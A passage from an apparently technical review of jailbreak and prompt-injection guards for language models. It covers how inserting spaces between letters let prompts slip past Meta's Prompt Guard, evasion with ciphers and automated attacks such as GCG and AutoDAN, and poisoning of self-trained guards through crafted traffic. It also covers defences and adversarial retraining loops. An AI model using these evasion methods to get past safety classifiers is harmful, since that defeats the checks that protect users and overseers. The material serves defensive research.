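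The test did not measure how often a chatbot behind the guard would have given a harmful answer. SC Media reports that ChatGPT and Claude understood a spaced-out instruction and refused to follow it. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in an AI incident database, records no actual harm from the flaw.

### Why the guard no longer recognised the words

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each one. Many tokenizers have a single token for a common word like "cat". In the most widely used design, tokens do not cross spaces, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, explain. The spaced version therefore becomes three separate tokens:

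| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| cat | [cat] | 1 |
| c a t | [c] [a] [t] | 3 |

None of the three letters on its own has anything to do with an animal, so the model has to combine them in its later layers to recover the word.

Priyanshu found the weakness by comparing the guard's embeddings with those of mDeBERTa before Meta's fine-tuning. For each token $t$, he took the average absolute difference between the two lists of $n$ numbers:

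$$d(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|e_i^{\text{guard}}(t) - e_i^{\text{base}}(t)\right|$$

Fine-tuning had changed the embeddings of words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" the most, and had barely changed those of single English letters, emojis and special symbols. This is probably because fine-tuning mostly adjusts the embeddings of tokens that occur in the training text, where isolated letters are rare. The guard had learned to associate attacks with certain words and phrases, which can also cause false alarms on harmless text. When the letters of a prompt are spaced out, none of those words appear as tokens.

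The embedding comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The average difference across all tokens was below 0.0003, so much of what the guard learned is probably in its other layers. An unchanged embedding also still identifies its letter. The guard more likely failed because fine-tuning gave it little training on words split into single letters. Retraining it on spaced text would have tested that, but Robust Intelligence did not report such an experiment, or separate results for adding spaces and removing punctuation.

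### Why a large model can still read the text

Zheng and colleagues tested how well language models handle text split in ways that didn't occur in their training. They had software split ordinary text into single characters before passing it to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 kept 62.0%. The models with the best normal scores also lost the least.

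This ability to answer sensibly appeared when developers trained the models to follow instructions. Earlier versions were trained only to continue text and often produced garbled output, though some of it showed partial understanding of the request. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the split text as misspelled, but the earlier versions imitate the apparent mistakes while the instruction-trained ones answer normally.

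The experiment changed only how the software split the text and added no spaces, so it is similar but not identical to the Prompt Guard case. The result may also differ outside English, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness varies between languages. Still, the result helps explain why the attack is useful. Developers keep guards small so that they run quickly, and the much larger model behind the guard can often read disguised text that the guard cannot.

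### Training on altered text and cleaning it up

One fix is to add spaced-out copies of prompts to the training data. The copies can keep their original labels, because spacing doesn't change what a prompt asks for. As with other disguises, the developer should space out harmless prompts too.

Another repair is to normalise the text, or convert it to a standard form, before the guard classifies it. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, offer some evidence on both repairs. They trained a small Polish safety classifier on text altered in several ways, but not by inserting spaces or repeating letters. They then altered 520 test prompts and measured how many of the classifier's predictions changed, with and without a program that cleaned up the text first.

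| Alteration | Included in training? | Predictions changed | Predictions changed after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | Yes | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits in place of letters | Yes | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Missing accents | Yes | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Inserted spaces | No | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | No | 14.6% | 3.0% |

The classifier coped better with the alterations it had trained on. The training may have helped, or the other alterations may simply damage the text more. The effect of the clean-up is clearer because the same classifier judged the same prompts before and after it. A heavy mixture of alterations was harder to undo, changing 12.4% of predictions before the clean-up and 7.8% after. Górski and colleagues caution that their program reverses changes they made themselves, so the test does not cover an adaptive attacker. Nearly all the test prompts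 were harmful, so the test also could not show whether the clean-up causes false alarms.

Prompt Guard has received this kind of repair. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for a third-party tool that runs the guard, describes a "hotfix" that removes spaces breaking up larger tokens, but it does not attribute the code to Meta. Cisco, which now owns Robust Intelligence, later updated the original account of the flaw to say that Meta had fixed it.

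Removing spaces can damage legitimate text. If a program also removes the wider gaps between words, "now here" becomes "nowhere". The developer can limit the damage by giving the cleaned copy only to the guard and the original to the chatbot.

A developer who combines both repairs has to apply them at the right stage. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on a detector of AI-written text, found that normalising the training data removed the alterations the detector needed to learn from. The final version of the detector trains on raw text and normalises only when classifying new text.

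### Counting characters per token

A developer can also look for signs of tampering without changing the text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Tokenizers have long tokens for strings common in their training data, so ordinary English has a high ratio. One 613-character passage took 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifted every letter, it took 294 tokens, or about 2.1 per token. The filter flags any prompt whose ratio is below a threshold, which ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 depending on the tokenizer.

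To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each in five ways: a shift cipher, reversed text, digits or symbols in place of letters, Base64, and binary code. The filter distinguished disguised prompts from ordinary ones with an overall accuracy of 99.7% to 99.9% on four tokenizers.

About 84% of the texts were disguised, so flagging everything would have been 84% accurate. The false positive rate could be as high as roughly 2% if all the errors fell on ordinary prompts. The paper describes choosing the thresholds on this dataset and does not mention a separate test set, so accuracy on new prompts may be lower.

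The five disguises did not include spaced-out letters, so the reported accuracy does not cover them. They should still be easy to catch, because each token would cover roughly one letter and one space, which gives a score of about 2.

The filter measures how unusual the text looks, not whether it is harmful. It would flag a programmer's harmless Base64 string and pass a harmful request in plain English. It can also mistake ordinary Chinese and Arabic for disguised text, because they have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer to recognise such scripts, but they do not try to detect disguised text written in them. A short disguised passage inside a long ordinary prompt may not lower the average number of characters per token enough to trigger the filter. They suggest checking a few tokens at a time instead, and give an example but no error rates.

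### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta announced the second version of Prompt Guard in April 2025 in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy*. The main change relevant to spaced-out letters is a modified tokenizer, which the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* describes as resisting "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". The card does not explain how the tokenizer works. Meta's documentation page *PromptGuard 2* calls the change a "tokenization fix" and claims more broadly that it ensures the guard can detect and prevent attempts to manipulate the input.

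Meta also enlarged the training data, changed the loss function to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, and dropped the injection label, which Meta had found too broad to be useful. The new guard labels as malicious only prompts that contain an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful.

The reported gains for the second version are large, but they don't measure how well the spacing repair works. Meta credits the new loss function, not the tokenizer, for the second version's much higher recall at a 1% false positive rate. In AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, the larger new model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the first version prevented 67.6%, when each was set to reduce the agents' usefulness by 3%. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, call the new guard's performance "clear state of the art". The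 model card gives no separate score for spaced-out text and still lists adaptive attacks as a limitation.

Repeating Priyanshu's test on the new guard would not show whether spacing still defeats it. Plain harmful requests are now outside the guard's scope, so it should label many of the 450 prompts benign even without the added spaces. A fair test would use normal and spaced versions of both harmless texts and explicit attempts to override instructions.

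Meta tells developers to move to the second version, but the first is still available. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Prompt Guard 86M*, shows about 4.5 million downloads. Anyone who runs that version without cleaning up the text first may still be exposed to the original weakness.

### How typical the gap was

Researchers tested six detection systems in 2025 and found that character-level changes could get attacks past them, so the problem was not limited to Meta. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at revealing this weakness. Meta's original tests apparently contained no text with such changes, so they would have produced the same high scores with or without the weakness. Adding more prompts like those already in the tests would not have exposed it.

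This gap was unusually easy to find and close, because Priyanshu could compare the public weights of the guard and its base model, and a simple rule can undo most of the spacing. Such rules do much less against attacks that work through the meaning of the text, because there is no original spelling to restore. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tests a program that cleans up text before a model chooses between several options. The program cut the success rate of tricks with unusual characters from 36.2% to 2.3%, although its developers knew the list of attack types when they wrote it. It cut the success rate of misleading descriptions and decoys only from 13.2% to 13.1%.

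## Can jailbreaks mined from real traffic keep a guard up to date?

A guard trained only once gets worse as jailbreaks change. If new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones, retraining the guard on recent traffic prevents most of that decline, and the guard can label the new data itself. It usually misses attacks that look entirely new, so developers need another way to find them before retraining can help.

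### What people try on real chatbots

Developers mine chat logs because users come up with tricks that attack generators miss. *WildTeaming at Scale* drew on 16,854 harmful prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The team identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of the prompts. GPT-4 then reduced each prompt to its plain request and listed the tactics added to it, including new ones. Merging tactics with similar definitions reduced 105,438 instances to 5,688 distinct tactics. The same method found 162 in 400 prompts from PAIR, an automated attacker. Those totals are hard to compare because the sample from the logs was 42 times as large. But real users also combined more tactics in each prompt, 6.3 on average compared with PAIR's 4.6.

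Jailbreak tactics change over time. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built JailbreakHub, a collection of 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest large family of similar jailbreaks stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because developers had patched their models against it. Two other large families appeared only after May 2023. Some users kept refining their jailbreaks, and 28 accounts did so for more than 100 days.

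Patches against known prompts did not last long either. In November 2023, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT on which about 71% of the tested jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still succeeded 47.7% of the time, and this rose to 85.7% when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words. A guard that recognises only the exact prompts in a collection would therefore offer little protection.

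Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, found early evidence that training on real traffic helps. They labelled 10,166 messages that users had sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7.1% were toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreaks. On the half set aside for testing, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10.5% of the jailbreaks. A small encoder trained on six older toxicity datasets flagged 5.1%, while the same encoder trained on the other half of ToxicChat flagged 83.5%. Both halves came from one website and the same two weeks, so the test could not measure how quickly such training goes out of date. The test also included only about 90 jailbreaks.

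### Choosing which messages to label

Most traffic is harmless, so labelling a random sample wastes most of the effort. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.017% of a sample of prompts sent to OpenAI's models contained hateful threats. At that rate, annotators would have to read almost 600,000 random prompts to find 100 threats.

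OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The team took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information, and scored every message with the latest classifier. It then selected messages in three ways:

- at random, so that the training data continued to resemble the traffic
- from those that scored above a threshold for some kind of harm
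- from those that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

The team also weighted each group by the square root of its size so that the most common kinds of traffic wouldn't dominate. A group with 100 times as many messages got only 10 times the weight. Annotators labelled the selection, the team retrained the classifier, and the new version scored the next sample. This brought in up to 22 times as many harmful examples and improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times.

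The classifier in this work was meant to detect harmful content, not jailbreaks. If it confidently scores a harmful message as safe, only the random selection can pick that message up, and that selection contains very few harmful messages. This weakness matters more for jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak of a guard is often a harmful message that the guard confidently scores as safe.

### A guard retrained every week

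*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how guards' performance changes over time. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated, although Piet and colleagues describe the data as real user interactions. To simulate them, the team used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on reusable jailbreak templates. They drew ten templates a day from a pool of 76, favouring popular ones in half of the draws and those quickly gaining votes in the other half, and added a different harmful request to each. About 900 more jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, which needed extensive relabelling because many of its entries were long role-play scenarios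 that worked for only one purpose. Each JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times on average, so a guard that has learned one has a good chance of recognising it again. This makes the test easier than live traffic with the same number of jailbreaks would be.

Even so, Piet and colleagues found that a guard got worse without updates. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

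They then compared two ways of retraining the guard every week. The first used correct labels for every new prompt, which would require people to read all the traffic. In the second, called self-training, the current guard labelled the week's prompts, and the team trained the next guard on those labelled prompts and all earlier data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period at two false positive rates.

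| Training after the first month | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the guard's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A guard can learn from its own labels because most new jailbreaks differed only slightly from old ones. If someone rewrites a third of a template that the guard already detects, the guard still flags the new version and trains on it. It can then detect a later version that keeps little of the original wording, because it has trained on the version in between.

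The results depended on how much data the team labelled at the start. When the team labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, self-training missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. A guard that the team never retrained missed 2.0%, and one retrained on human labels missed 0.2%. Retraining every month instead of every week raised the self-trained guard's misses to 3.3%. The team ran each variation only once, so a half-point difference between two guards may be chance, but the advantage of human labels is too large to dismiss as chance.

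Training only on the half of the new data that the guard was least certain about also failed, with 2.2% missed. OpenAI deliberately selected uncertain messages too, but had people label them. The guard's own label is most likely to be wrong on such messages, and a human label adds the most there.

Recent traffic also helps developers set a guard's threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may produce a different false positive rate on real users' messages. A developer with logs can measure that rate directly.

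### Looking for attacks the guard misses

Self-training fails when an attack looks nothing like the training data. Piet and colleagues tested the weekly retrained guard on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from their dataset. It flagged only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful answers from a chat model. If these prompts had arrived in normal traffic, most would have entered the next training set labelled harmless, which could have made the guard even less likely to flag them.

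The team therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which judges a prompt by its effect instead of its wording. It works in four steps:

1. OpenAI's moderation service checks the chatbot's response, and the process continues only if the response is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into the same surrounding text and sends them to a small chat model.
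4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

The variety of requests matters because some long prompts lead to the same harmful answer whatever request they contain. Across varied requests, such a prompt produces only one kind of harm, so the system does not mistake it for a reusable jailbreak.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. It did worse than the retrained guard on familiar attacks but much better on the two new ones, catching 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Many of the misses occurred because the language model in the second step could not separate gibberish from the request.

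The false positive rate is a problem if nobody checks the reports. If 1.75% of messages were jailbreaks, as in ToxicChat, about four in ten reports would be false. Piet and colleagues suggest showing the reports to analysts, who could add confirmed attacks to the guard's training data.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, examine a series of attacks instead of one prompt at a time. They start with several known sources, each an attack method used against a particular chat model. For a new prompt $X$, they calculate $p_k(X)$, roughly the share of prompts from source $k$ that are at least as unusual for that source as $X$ is. They judge this from the chat model's internal numbers. They then average over the last ten prompts and take the best-matching source:

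$$C_t = \min_k \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(X_r)$$

When a known source fits well, with values of $p_k$ around 0.5, $C_t$ is about 0.7, but it rises to about 3.9 when even the best match gives values around 0.02. The system raises an alarm when $C_t$ stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. $C_t$ uses the minimum across known sources so that a switch from one known attack to another does not count as something new.

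This method detected 45.8% of unseen sources. A version that used the whole history detected 64.8%, but old attacks could keep affecting its decisions. When Qian and colleagues added either version to Prompt Guard 2 or another recent detector, the combination caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The method assumes the series contains only attacks, so something else must first separate them from ordinary traffic.

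### Generating variants of a new attack

A developer who finds a new jailbreak may have only one example of it to train on. To get more, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model summarise how the example works and write up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They tested five ways of using these variants. The best was to fine-tune the guard, Llama Guard 2, on the variants and ordinary user prompts, then adjust its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

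The tests covered six attack strategies, with one observed example of each. Fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on modified versions of the same strategies, such as those using a different cipher. Training on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the team generated 1,000 variants per strategy. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, though the harmless prompts in training and testing both came from WildChat, which may have kept the increase small.

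The modified versions belong to the six strategies that the guard trained on, although Peng and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution". The benchmark has no unrelated attacks, so it cannot show whether the protection extends to them.

Later evidence suggests that jailbreaks mined from real traffic mostly do not keep a guard up to date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* follows a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor retrained on six new threats, one after another, from April 2026. The table shows the guard's F1 score on five of them.

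| New threat | Original guard | After training on earlier threats | After training on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Harmful requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

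Training on other threats raised the guard's score on a given threat by 3 to 11 points, and training on that threat itself added another 11 to 74. Scores on earlier threats stayed high because each round retrained the base model on all the data kept so far. The test prompts came mostly from Sangfor's own traffic, but the final guard also scored 92 to 97 on public versions of three jailbreak techniques.

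The Sangfor system is close to rapid response in practice. Staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples. The whole round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the samples were weak in that language.

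In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the discovery step as well. Their guard measures how far a prompt lies from the safe and unsafe examples in its training data, and updates itself only on prompts that lie far from both. It flagged 95.5% of new jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and typically needed two small updates to reach its best protection against a new attack. But when Sangfor's researchers tested it on the two kinds of misinformation in the table, which read like ordinary text, it never updated itself, and its F1 on territorial misinformation was 18.8.

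### What traffic cannot supply

Logs can contain every attack, but developers usually study only those that some tool has already flagged. WildTeaming considered only conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the prompt or the response. It then kept only prompts that led a test model to give an answer Llama Guard judged harmful. Attacks that these tools missed never entered the collection. Active monitoring can miss attacks in a similar way, because it begins with a moderation check of the response. *Lattice* (2026) looks for conversations that a general safety classifier flags but the guard does not. Updating its guard with eight such cases raised F1 from 86% to 93%, but this method cannot find an attack that both the classifier and the guard miss.

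Sangfor's software sorts unusual conversations into groups and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations, so staff may miss a rarely used attack unless a customer or the company's own testers report it.

Attackers can also poison the training data through the traffic they send. Someone who knew that a guard trained on its own labels could send many harmful prompts that it narrowly passes, so that they enter the training data as harmless. Sending many harmless prompts that it wrongly flags could make it block more ordinary text. Piet and colleagues did not test either attack, since they assumed an attacker who was unaware of the detector. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make such poisoning harder, but the effect of this safeguard has not been measured.

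Developers of open guards normally can't see the conversations their guards check, because these stay with the company that downloaded the guard. A small company may also see too few attacks to learn from. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) needs no existing logs. It searches public datasets and research papers for jailbreaks and compares incoming prompts with those it has found. It also checks responses, and when it catches an attack there, it adds the prompt to its collection. Starting with an empty collection, it went from detecting 3.3% of attacks to 80.0% after an average of 90 attack prompts. With a full collection, it detected about 93% to 94%. The test attacks also came from public collections, though, and detection was lowest, at 70% to 77%, for PAIR, which writes new prompts for each target.

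Relying on public sources also means waiting for attackers to publish. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks reached prompt websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users asked one another not to post it publicly.

Privacy concerns limit how researchers can collect and share real traffic. Piet and colleagues built their dataset from public sources because they could not test on providers' private traffic. Lin and colleagues used conversations from a demonstration whose website carried a notice that they might be published. They also removed personal details by hand and labelled all the data themselves instead of hiring outside workers. They still worried that attackers could search the published data for prompts that get past guards trained on it, and planned to require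 people to request access.

### How long a new attack stays usable

Retraining a guard on a schedule leaves an attacker time to use a new attack before the guard is updated. Suppose a developer retrains a guard every Monday at noon and needs two days to label a new attack. Suppose also that the developer notices the attack the first time someone uses it, that training takes no time, and that the new guard blocks the attack.

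If the attack first appears on Saturday at noon, its label is ready just in time for Monday's training, so the attack works for two days. If it appears a minute later, it misses that training and works until the following Monday, almost nine days. An attack is equally likely to appear at any point in the week, so the average is halfway between the two, or 5.5 days. In general, with a labelling delay of $d$ days and retraining every $T$ days, an attack works for at least $d$ days, at most just under $d + T$, and $d + T/2$ on average.

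| Schedule | Shortest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining, two days to label | 2 days | 9 days | 5.5 days |
| Weekly retraining, guard's own labels | 0 days | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Daily retraining, two days to label | 2 days | 3 days | 2.5 days |

The second row applies only to attacks the guard already recognises at least some of the time, because the guard cannot correctly label the others.

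Any delay in noticing an attack adds to these times. A developer who relied only on prompt websites to learn of new jailbreaks would typically notice them 23 days late, so with weekly retraining the average attack would work for 28.5 days. Daily retraining would reduce that only to 25.5 days.

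## Does repeated attacking and retraining produce lasting gains?

A guard retrained on traffic lags behind its attackers, because it can't learn from a new jailbreak until someone has used it. A developer can instead run an attack-and-retrain loop. In each round, the developer's own attacker searches for the current guard's errors, and the guard trains on them. Guards trained this way catch more attacks than guards trained once on a fixed set, including kinds of attack left out of training. But later rounds may add little, retrained guards sometimes miss attacks that earlier versions caught, and a guard that resists the attacker used in the loop can still fail against a different one.

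### Three rounds with crowdworkers

The loop of attacking and retraining came to text classifiers from software security, where one team builds a program, another tries to break it, and the builders fix what broke. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues applied it to a classifier of offensive language in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They first trained a small encoder on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They had two tries to earn each point, so they could learn from a failed first try.

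Once the team had 1,000 successful messages, it retrained the classifier and opened the next round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest version. The team trained each new version on the messages from all rounds so far, plus the Wikipedia comments and harmless chat messages. For comparison, it trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

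The table shows F1 for detecting offensive messages.

| Test messages | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Trained on ordinary offensive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, written to fool the original | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2, written to fool the original and version 1 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3, written to fool the original and version 2 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
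| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The zeros result from how the team collected the messages. Each round included only messages that fooled a classifier, so that classifier misses all of them, however many earlier attempts failed. The scores to the right of each zero measure the effect of retraining. Retraining corrected many of the errors, and training on 3,000 messages written against a classifier improved detection of such attacks far more than training on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages.

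The workers also had to change their approach. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and 9.8% of third-round ones. Workers earned fewer points on average with each round, which suggests the classifier was becoming harder to fool. But its score on the original Wikipedia comments fell by about five points.

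Version 3 has no score of zero because nobody ran a fourth round of single-message attacks against it. Its score of 59.9 measures how well it handles attacks on the previous version, and attackers in a new round would have found new errors.

Version 1 scored 32.1 on the third round, catching some messages even though all of them had fooled version 2. Version 2 had trained on everything version 1 had and more, but retraining had introduced some errors while fixing others. Each round had only 100 offensive test messages, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

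### How DARWIN automates both sides

Crowdworkers are slow, and 1,000 messages a round is not much data for a modern guard. *DARWIN* replaces the crowdworkers with an attack program that keeps a pool of disguise strategies. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200 as the program takes new ones from public sources, combines existing ones and revises ones that failed. A strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the others and works against a small chat model. The program can apply up to three strategies to the same request and uses the guard's verdicts to choose among them.

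The guard starts as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds, each continuing from the guard that the last round produced. If 20 attempts at disguising a prompt all fail to fool it, the guard trains on the last attempt anyway. Another language model first discards any disguised prompt whose task or correct label has changed. Each round then uses 500 examples:

| | Disguised | Original wording |
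|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless prompts | 225 | 225 |

That makes 10,000 examples in total, of which only 500 are disguised harmful prompts, compared with about 20,000 such prompts in WildGuard's training set. DARWIN can work with so few because it starts with a trained guard and searches for prompts that guard gets wrong. The large share of harmless prompts is meant to limit over-blocking.

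The guard's loss has one part for each column of the table. In the notation of the min-max objective, with $x'$ for the disguised version of a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x', y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

The team set $\lambda$ to 1, so both parts of the loss count equally. To see what the second part does, suppose the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 on a disguised prompt and 0.9 on the original. One possible update changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3, and another changes them to 0.6 and 0.9. The first update has the lower loss on the disguised prompt, 0.22 compared with 0.51. Adding the loss on the original prompt gives totals of 1.43 and 0.62, so training favours the second update. The second part of the loss therefore penalises updates that improve the guard on disguised prompts but make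 it worse on plain ones.

### What the loop added to recall

The developers compared the full loop with simpler training methods that used the same budget and number of samples. The table shows average recall on nine public benchmarks of harmful prompts.

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| One fixed set of attacks, made by the final attacker | 89.6% |
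| New attacks each round, attacker frozen at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, attacker frozen at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, but without the current guard's feedback | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

Ordinary training on a fixed set produced 4.9 of the 10.3 points of improvement over Qwen3Guard. Generating attacks against the current guard with the same 200 strategies added 2.9 points, and letting the attacker develop alongside the guard added another 2.5. A larger pool of strategies doesn't by itself explain the last gain, since a pool that grew without using the guard's verdicts did slightly worse than a full-sized pool that never changed. The team lists only one random seed for training, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

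One benchmark, S-Eval, also accounts for about 40% of the average gain. Recall on S-Eval rose from 52.0% to 90.0%, compared with an average rise of 6.8 points on the other eight benchmarks.

All nine are static test sets, and a guard can have high recall on them yet provide almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. The original Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, one of the nine. DARWIN's attacker then disguised HarmBench's requests, with up to 60 tries for each, and got 99.7% of them past the same guard, needing fewer than three tries on average.

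In a harder test, the developers reserved 30 strategies that rest on different mechanisms from those in training, applied them to 100 harmful requests, and kept the resulting prompts fixed. The guard saved when the pool held 50 strategies passed 54% of these prompts as safe, and the guard saved at 200 passed 26%. The final figure was 38% without the guard's feedback and 49% when the pool stayed at 50 strategies. More rounds against the same 50 strategies would thus have helped little against unfamiliar ones. The gains on unfamiliar attacks came from the variety of attacks in training, and they are the best evidence that the loop improves a guard against more than its own training attacks.

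A quarter of the unfamiliar prompts still got through. This figure counts single prompts, so an attacker who made several attempts at each request would succeed more often. The families were also new only to DARWIN's own training, and Qwen3Guard may have seen some of them in earlier training.

### Reading a table of attackers against guards

Repeated attacking and retraining produces a series of attackers and a series of guards. Testing each attacker against each guard reveals much more than a single success rate. The table below uses invented numbers, and each cell gives the attack success rate for one pairing. Guard 1 has trained against attacker 1, guard 2 against attacker 2, and so on.

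| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 | Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 20% | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| Attacker 2 | 60% | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 75% | 55% | 21% | 13% |
| Attacker 4 | 85% | 70% | 58% | 22% |

Each row shows one attacker's success rate against increasingly strong guards. Attacker 2's rate falls from 60% to 10%, which looks like excellent progress. Each column shows how one guard performs against increasingly strong attackers, and guard 1's failure rate rises from 20% to 85%.

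The diagonal, from 20% at the top left to 22% at the bottom right, shows each guard against the attacker it has just trained on. A developer who published only the diagonal could describe every guard as fairly robust. The cells directly below it show each guard against an attacker that has since had time to study it. Those success rates are 60%, 55% and 58%, so after three rounds of training, an attacker who moves last still succeeds about as often as before. Guard 4 has no such cell because no attacker has studied it yet. The top right corner shows forgetting, since attacker 1's success rate had dropped to 8% and is back at 24%.

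*DARWIN* tests seven attackers against seven guards, saved as the pool of attack strategies grew from 50 to 200. Each attacker had 60 tries per HarmBench request and could adapt its choice of strategies to the guard. The attacker with 150 strategies got 84% of the requests past the guard saved at 50. Because this pairs a much newer attacker with an older guard, it shows the attacker's progress but is little evidence of how a guard that has kept pace would perform. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, which is evidence against widespread forgetting. Still, the developers conclude that newly evolved attacks continue to expose weaknesses, and they recommend continuing the cycle of attacking and retraining.

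### Small gains after the second round

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the cells around the diagonal. Its guard protects AI agents by checking each action before the software carries it out. When the guard rejects an action, it explains why in a message, which helps an honest agent correct its plan but also gives an attacker hints. The guard's weights never change. Instead, a language model rewrites the guard's written rules after each round, and the attacker has a similar collection of tactics.

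The team ran four rounds on 65 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, then tested every attacker against every guard on the same tasks, with five attempts each. Averaged over all attackers, attack success fell from 51.0% with the untrained guard to 36.5% after the first round and 32.7% after the second. After that it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The attackers, meanwhile, kept finding something new:

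| Guard | Attacker from the same round | Next attacker |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After round 2 | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| After round 3 | 37.5% | 39.1% |

Each new attacker raised the success rate against the current guard only slightly. One pair of tasks is worth about 1.5 points, so the increases amount to one, three and one additional successes. They are more consistent with a near-stalemate than with either side gaining a growing advantage.

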